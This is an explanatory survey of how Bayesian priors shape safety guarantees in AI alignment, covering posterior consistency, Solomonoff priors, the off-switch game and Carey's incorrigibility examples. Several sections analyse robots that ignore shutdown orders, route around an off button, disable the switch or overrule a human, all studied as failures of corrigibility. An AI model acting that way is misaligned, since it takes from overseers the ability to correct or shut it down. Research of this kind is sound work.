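# How the choice of prior affects safety guarantees in Bayesian approaches to AI alignment

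## What a prior is and when data overrides it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Several proposals have the system reason by Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much evidence should change a belief. A Bayesian system starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each one. These starting probabilities are its prior, and the probabilities it holds after updating on data are its posterior. Designers set the prior before learning begins, either explicitly or implicitly through their choice of a neural network's architecture, initial weights and training method.

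Many of these proposals come with a mathematical guarantee, for instance that a robot will let a human switch it off, or that an estimate of the risk of harm will not fall below the real risk. The proofs rely on assumptions about the prior. The most common is realizability, which means that the system considers the true hypothesis and gives it prior weight above zero. Designers cannot check this directly because they do not know the true hypothesis either. Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied when data overrides the prior, and their results are less reassuring than the usual reply that data will make the choice of prior hardly matter.

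### Bayes's rule in odds form

With only two hypotheses in play, the truth and one rival, Bayes's rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under the true hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the true hypothesis, and every observation is twice as likely under it as under the rival. Ten observations multiply the odds by 1,024, making them about even, and after twenty the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis. But if its prior probability is exactly zero, no amount of data can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

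Logarithms make the effect of evidence easier to track. Odds of 1 to 1,000 against the truth put it about ten bits behind its rival, and each observation in the example closes the gap by one bit. Real evidence is usually weaker and noisier. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, for independent observations, the log odds start at the log of the prior odds and rise, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. That amount is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between truth and rival, which is the average log likelihood ratio when the data comes from the truth. If the truth is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the rival is a fair coin, the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per toss, so closing the ten-bit gap takes about 340 tosses. It takes longer if the prior favors the rival more heavily or if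 the rival closely resembles the truth.

Another guarantee covers the period before data overrides the prior. A Bayes mixture averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Under log loss, a predictor loses −log p when it gave probability p to what then happened. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the standard result that, on any sequence of data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given hypothesis by at most −log w, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. This holds because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes w times the hypothesis's own probability, so it cannot be smaller than that term.

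If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's total excess loss over all predictions is at most about ten bits. This is an excellent guarantee for forecasting, but a weaker one for safety, because the entire loss can come from a single prediction, and one mistake can be enough for a disaster. The bound allows the mixture to assign a probability of one in a thousand to an event that is certain under the true hypothesis.

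### When the posterior finds the truth

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it concentrates on the truth as data accumulates. Bengio and colleagues state a consistency result for a countable class of hypotheses, meaning one whose members fit in a numbered list, and data points drawn independently from the same distribution. If the prior gives the truth any positive weight, and no two hypotheses are the same distribution, then with probability one the posterior weight of the truth tends to 1, and from some finite time onwards the truth stays the most probable hypothesis. The size of the prior weight does not change where the posterior ends up, but it does affect how long the posterior takes to get close, and the theorem gives no bound on the finite time.

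Without independent draws, the posterior on the truth need not approach 1. But for any small number δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of one in a thousand and a δ of 1%, that lower bound is one in 100,000. The mixture's predictions of the next observation still converge to the correct ones without independence, as Sterkenburg shows from a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. A system can therefore forecast its data almost perfectly and never learn which hypothesis is true. This matters when two hypotheses predict the same data but differ on what is safe.

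Uncountable classes, such as the possible biases of a coin or all the probability distributions over the whole numbers, are common but harder to handle. A single hypothesis in such a class typically has weight zero, so consistency means that the posterior concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior is consistent with probability one, under very mild conditions. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) calls the result stunning in its generality but notes that it covers only a set of truths with prior probability 1. The exceptions have probability zero under the prior, but someone who doubts the prior has little reason to accept that they are negligible.

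Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) showed how bad the exceptions can be. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior is consistent exactly when the prior puts some mass in every neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many outcomes, this condition is no longer enough. For any wrong distribution, Freedman constructed a prior that meets the condition but whose posterior converges, for almost every data sequence, to certainty in that wrong distribution. The problem lies in the tails. Only finitely many outcomes have been observed at any point, so the posterior depends on the prior for the rest, and a prior with strong assumptions about them can lead it to the wrong distribution.

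Even priors that practising Bayesians have recommended can keep an estimate from converging on the truth. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives examples in response to people who said nobody would use such a prior. In one example, the task is to find the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. For certain three-humped shapes, the Bayesian estimate settles a fixed distance to the left of the true centre about half the time and the same distance to the right the other half, however much data arrives. The average or the median would have found the centre. The paper also cites a 1965 result of Freedman's that this kind of failure is, in a topological sense, the typical case for a pair of prior and truth.

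Some statisticians took this result as a verdict against Bayesian methods, but *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes only that the theorem lacked a condition, which Lorraine Schwartz had already published in 1965. Her condition requires the prior to put mass in every neighbourhood of the truth as measured by relative entropy, a stricter notion of closeness than the one Freedman's priors satisfy. Good priors therefore exist for these problems, but checking that a prior does not rule out the truth is not enough to find them. Requiring everything to be computable does not help either. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, prove that arbitrarily close to any pair of prior and truth in Freedman's setting there is a computable prior, with a computable truth, for which the posterior fails.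 Bengio and colleagues call the uncountable case "delicate" and restrict their own theorem to countable classes.

### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

If realizability fails, meaning the true hypothesis is not in the class, the posterior does not indicate this, because its probabilities still sum to 1 over the hypotheses in the class. For independent data, it usually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that several hypotheses may survive in the limit, and that in some cases the posterior never settles. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the analysis to very large classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

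A system might consider only two hypotheses about the same 60% coin, that its bias is 50% or 80%. The 50% hypothesis is closer to the true bias in relative entropy (0.03 bits against 0.15), so each toss favours it by about 0.12 bits on average. After a thousand tosses, the odds in its favour are around 2¹²² to 1, and the system is close to certain of a false hypothesis.

Small errors in a model are sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve and mistakenly assumes bell-shaped errors will still recover the right curve. But relative entropy measures average predictive accuracy, not the stakes of an error. If a hypothesis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million per trial when the real chance is one in a thousand, its relative entropy from the truth is under 0.01 bits. That is less than a third of the relative entropy from mistaking the 60%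 coin for a fair one. Suppose the truth combines the coin and the disaster, and a class contains two hypotheses, one wrong only about the coin and the other wrong only about the disaster. The posterior will favour the one that understates the chance of disaster a thousandfold.

### The universal prior and its dependence on a machine

Because leaving the truth out does so much harm, a prior that left nothing out would be useful. On the ordinary Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg describes it, this cannot be done, because a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff nevertheless proposed a candidate, the universal prior. It is defined using a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The hypotheses are all the programs that generate data, and each gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its description length, the number of bits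 in the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000, as in the first example. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight. If one of them is true, the loss bound above limits the excess prediction error in learning it to L bits, where L is that hypothesis's description length.

The description length depends on the machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the underlying inequality, in which the probability that the universal prior assigns to any data is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that any other machine assigns to it, where K is the length of the code that makes the reference machine imitate the other one. When the other machine is also universal,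 that code is an interpreter, and the inequality also holds with the two machines swapped. Two universal priors therefore differ by at most constant factors. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives this as the reason theorists in the area treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. On data from a computable source, predictions from either prior converge on the correct ones.

The constants in the invariance theorem are not necessarily small. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that they are small if everyone agrees on one sensible reference machine and describes their preferred languages to it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) stresses how strongly the results depend on the machine, and cites a proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy can be optimal under some choice of it. These claims are compatible, because people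 can agree on a sensible machine even though perverse ones exist. But the invariance theorem does not distinguish sensible machines from perverse ones. An interpreter of 1,000 bits is a short piece of software, yet it allows prior odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The theorem also covers only prediction, so it gives no similar assurance for AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on a universal prior. A prior that includes every program may also include malign hypotheses, which predict well until a false prediction would serve the aims of agents inside them.

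Another difficulty is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument, in the short form Sterkenburg gives, shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can follow this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

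Defenders of the universal prior as a foundation for real systems rely on two incompatible replies. They answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge, and the objection that nobody can compute these priors by saying that computable approximations exist. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequences ruled out can differ between approximations. When two priors rule out different sequences, the convergence theorem no longer applies, and updating on the same evidence may move them towards complete disagreement. A prior that a machine can use therefore comes without guaranteed convergence. A defender might say that the approximation is only a tool for estimating one's real, uncomputable prior. But a physical machine acts on what it computes, and it is hard to see in what sense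 it would hold the other prior.

### Four ways a prior can break a safety guarantee

Data most clearly fails to override a prior when the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability. More data then only makes the system more confident in the wrong hypothesis closest to the truth. By Putnam's argument, every system that runs on a computer gives zero probability to some computable truths, so the practical question is whether those truths matter.

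If the prior gives the truth too little weight, the consistency theorems still hold and enough data would eventually correct the problem, but harm can come first. Low weight also weakens guarantees that are meant to hold from the first day. For example, a safety check that ignores hypotheses below some probability threshold is guaranteed to keep considering the truth only if the threshold is below the floor of δ times the truth's prior weight. The less prior weight the truth has, the lower the threshold must be.

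Data cannot override the prior when the true hypothesis and a rival assign the same probability to every observation, even if the prior gives the truth plenty of weight. The likelihood ratio is then 1 at every step, so the prior odds never change. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis predicts a signal whenever harm has occurred, and another predicts it whenever harm is recorded as having occurred. While the recording equipment works, the two hypotheses agree on every observation, and their posterior ratio stays at the ratio the designers chose. If the equipment fails, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis, because the system's data is the recording. The countable-class theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that no two hypotheses are the same distribution. In such cases, a designer needs a different kind of data or a rule for acting that is safe under both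 hypotheses.

An agent's prior affects what data it sees, because its data depends on its actions and its actions depend on its prior. The theorems so far leave this out, since they assume the data arrives regardless of what the system believes. For example, suppose a machine has two levers. The first pays a small, known sum. The second pays a large sum under the true hypothesis and destroys the machine under the rival, and the prior puts 99.9% on the rival. The machine always pulls the first lever and learns nothing, since both hypotheses predict the same small payment. Pulling the second lever would provide the evidence to correct the prior, but the prior keeps the machine from pulling it. In economics, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study a closely related loop in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, where an agent acts on a possibly wrong model, observes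 the consequence and updates. They point out that the agent's behaviour sometimes never settles down. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore, but designers may be reluctant to do that when one of the hypotheses predicts that exploring is fatal.

### Priors over worlds, policies and goals

These failures take different forms depending on what the hypotheses describe. In some proposals, the hypotheses are theories about how the environment works and what will follow from an action, which observation can test fairly directly. In others, they are policies, meaning rules that pick an action for each situation, and the system tries to infer from demonstrations which policy a human demonstrator is following. If the prior gives the demonstrator's actual policy zero probability, the system will depart from the demonstrator's behavior in ways that no number of further demonstrations will correct.

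A third group puts the prior over goals, usually written as reward functions that score outcomes by how much a person wants them. The system can't observe goals directly, only what people do and say, so it needs an assumption about how someone with a given goal would behave to calculate the likelihoods in Bayes's rule. That assumption can be wrong even when the prior over goals is faultless. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the system observes, more observation won't change their prior odds relative to each other.

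## The off-switch game: how uncertainty about human goals produces deference

The simplest safety guarantee that depends on a prior over goals concerns an off switch. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead an assistance game, a model in which a robot maximises a human's reward function that only the human knows. The aim is corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. The robot can gain from letting the human stop it because it learns something about the goal from the human's decision, and how much it expects to gain depends on its prior.

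### The game and the deference incentive

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, which may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

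Human and robot receive the same payoff. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, then waiting is worth E[π(U)U] on average. Without the human, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. The deference incentive is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits if Δ is positive. If Δ is negative, it acts at once when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative. All the averages use the robot's own beliefs, so Δ is the gain the robot expects from waiting, which can differ from the human's actual gain.

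In most decision problems, only the mean of a prior over rewards affects behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function will behave the same if it replaces its uncertainty with the average reward. The spread of the prior matters in the off-switch game because the human's choice is evidence about U, the utility of the robot's proposed action. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the robot could expect from making the best choice itself.

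### With a rational human, almost any prior is enough

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. The payoff from waiting is then U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. This payoff is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and waiting is never worse than the alternatives.

To see when it is strictly better, compare it with each alternative. Waiting instead of acting at once avoids the losses from harmful actions, and waiting instead of switching off keeps the gains from good ones. Δ is the smaller of the two benefits:

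Δ = min( Pr(U<0) · E[−U | U<0], Pr(U>0) · E[U | U>0] )

If the prior puts weight on both signs of U, both terms are positive and waiting is the only best choice.

This requires very little of the prior, not even realizability. Suppose the prior allows only the values −1 and +5, and the true value is −3. The robot still waits, and the human switches it off. A robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good also waits.

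However, the theorem guarantees only that Δ is positive, and it can be tiny. Suppose the prior is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ. For a rational human and a positive mean, the formula becomes

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−μ/σ) is the prior probability that the action is harmful. At σ = 2, Δ is about 0.40. At σ = 1 it is 0.083, and at σ = 0.25 it is 0.000002.

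The game also assumes that asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relax this assumption (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games). They imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and conclude that a robot that counts the demand on people's attention as a penalty will sometimes act without asking. In the Gaussian example, a penalty of 0.01 per question leaves deference in place at σ = 2 and σ = 1 but removes it at σ = 0.25, with the change at about σ = 0.58. A prior that gives harm some weight is then no longer enough for deference, because the expected harm that asking would prevent must also exceed the penalty.

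Learning can move a robot across that line. Suppose it starts at σ = 2 and receives independent readings of U, each with a standard error of 2. If its mean estimate stays at 1, eleven readings bring σ down to 0.58, and the robot stops asking. Freedman and Gleave discuss the limiting case, "fully updated deference", in which a robot has learned all it can and may have no uncertainty left to make it defer. This does little harm if the robot has learned the right thing, but a robot with a wrong prior or a wrong model of its evidence can become just as confident. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the switch is the only source of information about the goal. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

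Repeating the game can cause a different problem, in which the robot disobeys so that it can keep looking for a good action. Freedman and Gleave consider 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human orders it to shut down. Obeying would mean giving up 99 rounds in which it might find the good action, so it does nothing for the rest of that round and makes another proposal in the next. If the human has a third reply, "wait", the robot obeys, because it can then take a shutdown order to mean that no remaining action is worth trying.

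### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Their Theorem 2 gives the deference incentive for a Gaussian prior and any smooth pattern of human error:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that the human corrects the robot, by stopping an action it would have taken or allowing one it would have dropped. The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose from these corrections if they were unrelated to U. The first term is the value of the information in them. π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and E[π′] is its average over the prior. If approval does not depend on value, π′ is zero and the robot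 has no reason to wait. The robot also has no reason to wait if it is certain of U, because σ² is then zero.

The proof uses an identity for Gaussian variables, E[U·π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, we subtract μ, the value of acting at once, to get σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human stops the robot. A rational human's approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the prior density at zero, φ(μ/σ)/σ. Substituting this gives the formula used in the Gaussian example.

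For human error, the paper uses a soft-max model, in which the probability of a wrong decision is 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)). Mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. A larger β means a less reliable human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that in this case waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

Bayes's rule in odds form explains the threshold. Suppose μ is positive and the robot knows that the action's value is either +x or −x. Its prior odds in favour of +x are e^(2μx/σ²) to 1. The human is e^(x/β) times as likely to stop the action if its value is −x as if it is +x, so a stop outweighs the prior if x/β is greater than 2μx/σ². The x cancels, leaving the condition that μ is less than σ²/(2β). The robot waits if the human's decision is strong enough evidence to overturn its prior. If μ is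 negative, the same threshold applies to |μ|, but a robot beyond it switches itself off instead of acting, which is usually the safer way to fail.

Neither the Gaussian prior nor the soft-max human is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any prior and any pattern of error. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who maximises the true utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. Five numbers then determine the robot's best move: the probability that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting at once beats waiting if the expected benefit lost through wrongful stops is greater than the expected harm prevented by rightful ones. (The printed corollary has a slip in its formula, but this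 is the condition that follows from the model.)

The table applies these results to the Gaussian example with mean 1. It shows how unreliable the human can be before the robot stops waiting. The last column assumes that the human errs equally often whatever the stakes.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior probability of harm | Largest β at which the robot waits | Largest fixed error rate at which it waits |
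|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.031 | 0.0002% |

With the narrowest prior, the robot stops deferring if the human makes just two errors per million decisions. But this result is sensitive to the prior's tail. If 1% of the prior weight moves from that bell curve to a disaster with utility −10, the expected harm that waiting prevents rises from 0.000002 to 0.1. The robot will then ask even though asking lowers its utility by 0.01, and it tolerates a fixed human error rate of about 9%. A robot can therefore be very confident about its action and still defer, provided its prior gives enough weight to bad outcomes.

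### The cost of a prior that is too wide

Since uncertainty makes the robot defer, a designer might want to make it more uncertain than the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how values of U vary across customers, and the robot will receive a noisy reading of its own customer's preference. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to believe the reading is noisier than it is.

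In the simulations, this raises Δ and lowers the value that the robot delivers. Value peaks when the robot's spread equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior. A robot that discounts good evidence about its customer is worse at picking an action to propose, and the off switch can only block a poor proposal, not replace it with a better one. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so extra deference is likely to reduce value most in the complex systems where people would most want it. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. A prior that matches the real uncertainty would solve both problems, but a designer may not know how large that uncertainty is.

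### Private information and other robots

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, relax this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files and the robot writes code to do it. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code suits only one of them, with all four combinations equally likely. The user sees only the version and the robot sees only the type of code. Running the code pays:

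| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the robot runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about code for version 2.0, which might crash the computer. That policy earns 1.75, and no other policy earns more. So even with a perfectly rational human and shared goals, the best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch.

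Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting remains optimal if the robot's observations add nothing to what the human knows, or if the robot can tell the human everything it has seen. Otherwise, more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three system versions, the robot always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the robot send more messages can also make it wait less often if it still can't share everything it has seen.

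Under the game's payoffs, the human gains whenever the robot chooses not to ask. The paper's concern is that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. The game also assumes that the human and robot start from the same prior over states, and the paper leaves differing priors to future work. That assumption matters in practice because designers choose the robot's prior and users have their own.

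Agrawal and colleagues extend the off-switch game to multiple agents. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one manager, who makes soft-max errors with β = 1. Each agent has Gaussian beliefs about the two campaigns' profits, with mean 0.48 for its own, −0.48 for the other, and standard deviation 1 for both. If the other agent were off, either agent would wait for the manager's approval, because 0.48 is just below the 0.5 threshold for launching without asking. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60. An agent that waits then risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is for both to launch without asking. When the total value is just the sum of the two actions' values, agents that defer alone also defer together.

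### Learning the goal from choices

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot forms this belief from a message the human sends first, which lists the human's choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot starts with a Gaussian process prior over utility functions and updates it on these choices. It then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer to the human. The human's rationality is bounded, so random noise affects both the choices in the message and the later decision about the switch.

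The results match those of the original game. Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If the human is noisy, a robot without uncertainty never defers, while an uncertain robot defers if its posterior is wide enough relative to the noise. If sending messages lowers the payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers even to a rational human.

The same paper also compared ways of calculating the posterior, using 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots using three approximations that kept some uncertainty made broadly similar decisions, and all of them sometimes deferred. A wide prior therefore produces no deference if the learning method discards the uncertainty.

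A robot with a sound prior over human goals can also become less deferential if it misinterprets people's choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who has to choose between two options that she cannot compare. She may choose differently on different occasions, and a robot that assumes she can always rank the options will take the reversals as a sign of irrationality. By Theorem 2, the robot has less reason to wait when the human seems less reliable.

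The signalling game assumes that human and robot both know the prior. The paper on the game describes this as unlikely in real applications, and leaves open how far its results depend on the assumption and whether designers could build priors that favour deferring. The designer's trade-off partly answers the second question. Such priors exist, but one that exaggerates the uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Putting extra weight on disasters may reduce usefulness less than widening the whole prior, since it need not change how the robot ranks ordinary actions.

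### Can deference do without a good prior?

The off-switch game was appealing because designers who couldn't write down the right reward function could rely on the robot to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that designers face the same difficulty in choosing the robot's prior. In his main example, a robot decides whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Its prior for the value of the booking is uniform between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking first is worth 40.5. But if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a noisy channel, a lie or self-deception, booking without asking is worth more.

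The 1.2% comes from the prior. Averaged over the prior, the good outcomes contribute 40.5 and the bad ones 0.5, a ratio of 81 to 1. Deferring is better only if Alice gives more than 81 correct answers for each error. With a prior uniform between −40 and 60, the ratio is 18 to 8, and the robot would defer even if she were wrong 30% of the time. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident prior will stop the robot from deferring.

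He also distinguishes deferring to Alice from listening to her. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time and she says no, the robot updates correctly by Bayes's rule and still assigns a probability of about 16% to her wanting the hotel. It expects booking to gain 45 if she wants it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so it overrules her and books.

The robot might not even accept the information it would gain by deferring to the human. Theorem 1 resembles I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes's rule. Neth doubts that real systems will meet these conditions, partly because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. An agent that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly can rationally refuse free information, and so can one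 that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

One reply is that a robot with good reasons for its confidence should sometimes overrule a mistaken human. Neth accepts that this can look fine from the outside if the prior is reasonable, but he objects that a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function, and that one failure to defer could be irreversible. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because under the five-number condition a designer needs only the balance of expected benefit and harm and the human's error rates, which is much less than a full account of what people value. But for a confident robot, that balance depends mostly on the probability it gives to rare disasters, and ordinary data provides little evidence about those, as the earlier example of the coin and the disaster showed.

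Other researchers look for guarantees that depend less on the prior. *New paper*, a 2017 notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Ryan Carey's counterexamples to the off-switch result, argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that a single small, verified module works correctly. This is easier to check than an entire prior. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate utility terms in a strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the off switch accessible ranked above the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. The agent defers because of this ranking, not because it is uncertain about what people want.

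## Assistance agents whose model of the human is wrong

In the off-switch game, a robot waits for a rational human because it expects to learn something about the value of its action from the human's decision. That expectation depends on the robot's model of what the human wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of small games in which programmers got part of that model wrong.

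### A sign error in the reward function

The robot chooses between a safe action, which has a reward of 1, and a risky action, which has a reward of 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action's reward is either 2 or −50. The human orders one of the two actions. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to update its belief about θ based on the order, and takes the action with the higher expected reward. It assumes that the human orders the better action, except for a less than 1% chance that the order is random.

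A robot with the correct reward function does what the human wants, because an order for the safe action makes it almost certain that θ is 1. But in 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action pays 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. No value of θ would make the safe action better, so the robot takes an order for it as a slip and ignores it. The best payoffs the human can get are:

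| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward function (90%) | 2 | 1 |
| Sign error (10%) | 2 | −50 |

The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5, to −1.05, so the human would do better to leave the robot switched off.

Carey then lets the human order the robot to shut down, for a payoff of 0, after it has chosen the risky action but before the action takes effect. The faulty robot still decides whether to obey, and it ignores the order because it expects a payoff of at least 2 from continuing. The average payoff stays at −1.05. The off-switch theorem gives no protection because this robot assigns zero probability to its action being harmful.

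### Hard-coded overrides

Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes. Carey's human then orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A correct robot delivers 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. (A human who also lets the risky action go ahead when θ is 0 can get 1.45.)

This works only if the robot has to pass through the state in which the shutdown command applies. In the next game, it can reach the risky payoff by another route. The faulty robot knows about its override and knows that people occasionally give a random order, so it expects to do slightly better by avoiding the button. In 5% of cases, the human again loses 50.

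Carey tries to remove the motive by changing the reward for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth nothing. A subtler scheme, called utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on. The outcome then depends on small differences in reward between the main route and the detour round the button. If the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward, it stays on the main route and the 0.9 strategy works. If the detour slightly raises the reward, perhaps because the robot can put the button's hardware to another use, it takes the detour and the average is negative again.

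### The same failure from a wrong prior

In Carey's worked example, the error is in the reward function, but the paper adds that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". In a simple version with the same payoffs, the robot has the correct reward function but the wrong prior. The true chance that θ is 1 is still one half, but the robot starts with a probability of one in a billion. Each human order has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the robot knows this.

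An order for the safe action multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 999, which raises the probability to only about one in a million, so the robot takes the risky action. The shutdown order multiplies the odds by 999 again, which raises the probability to about one in a thousand. Carrying on then has an expected reward of 2 − 52 × 0.001, or about 1.95, against 0 for shutting down, so the robot carries on and the human loses 50. If one robot in ten has this prior, the best average is −1.05, as with the sign error.

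A third order would have stopped the robot, because it would have raised the probability to about 50% and the robot stops once the probability passes 1 in 26. This prior gives the truth so little weight that the harm comes before the evidence can correct it. The sign error is more like a prior of zero, since a robot that considers only 2 + 52θ in effect gives the true reward function no weight.

Each order in this example provides about ten bits of evidence. Ordinary behaviour can provide far less. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building task. One block sits on top of another, and the human and then the robot each add one more. The human's goal requires both new blocks to be at the side. The only other goal the robot considers requires one at the side and one on top, in either order. Placing a block at the side is the only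 good move for the first goal and one of two equally good moves for the second, so when the human makes that move, the odds in favour of the true goal only double.

A robot that began with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong goal still favours that goal, so it puts the last block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the same wrong structure. The human cannot prevent this. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the likelihood ratio never exceeds two.

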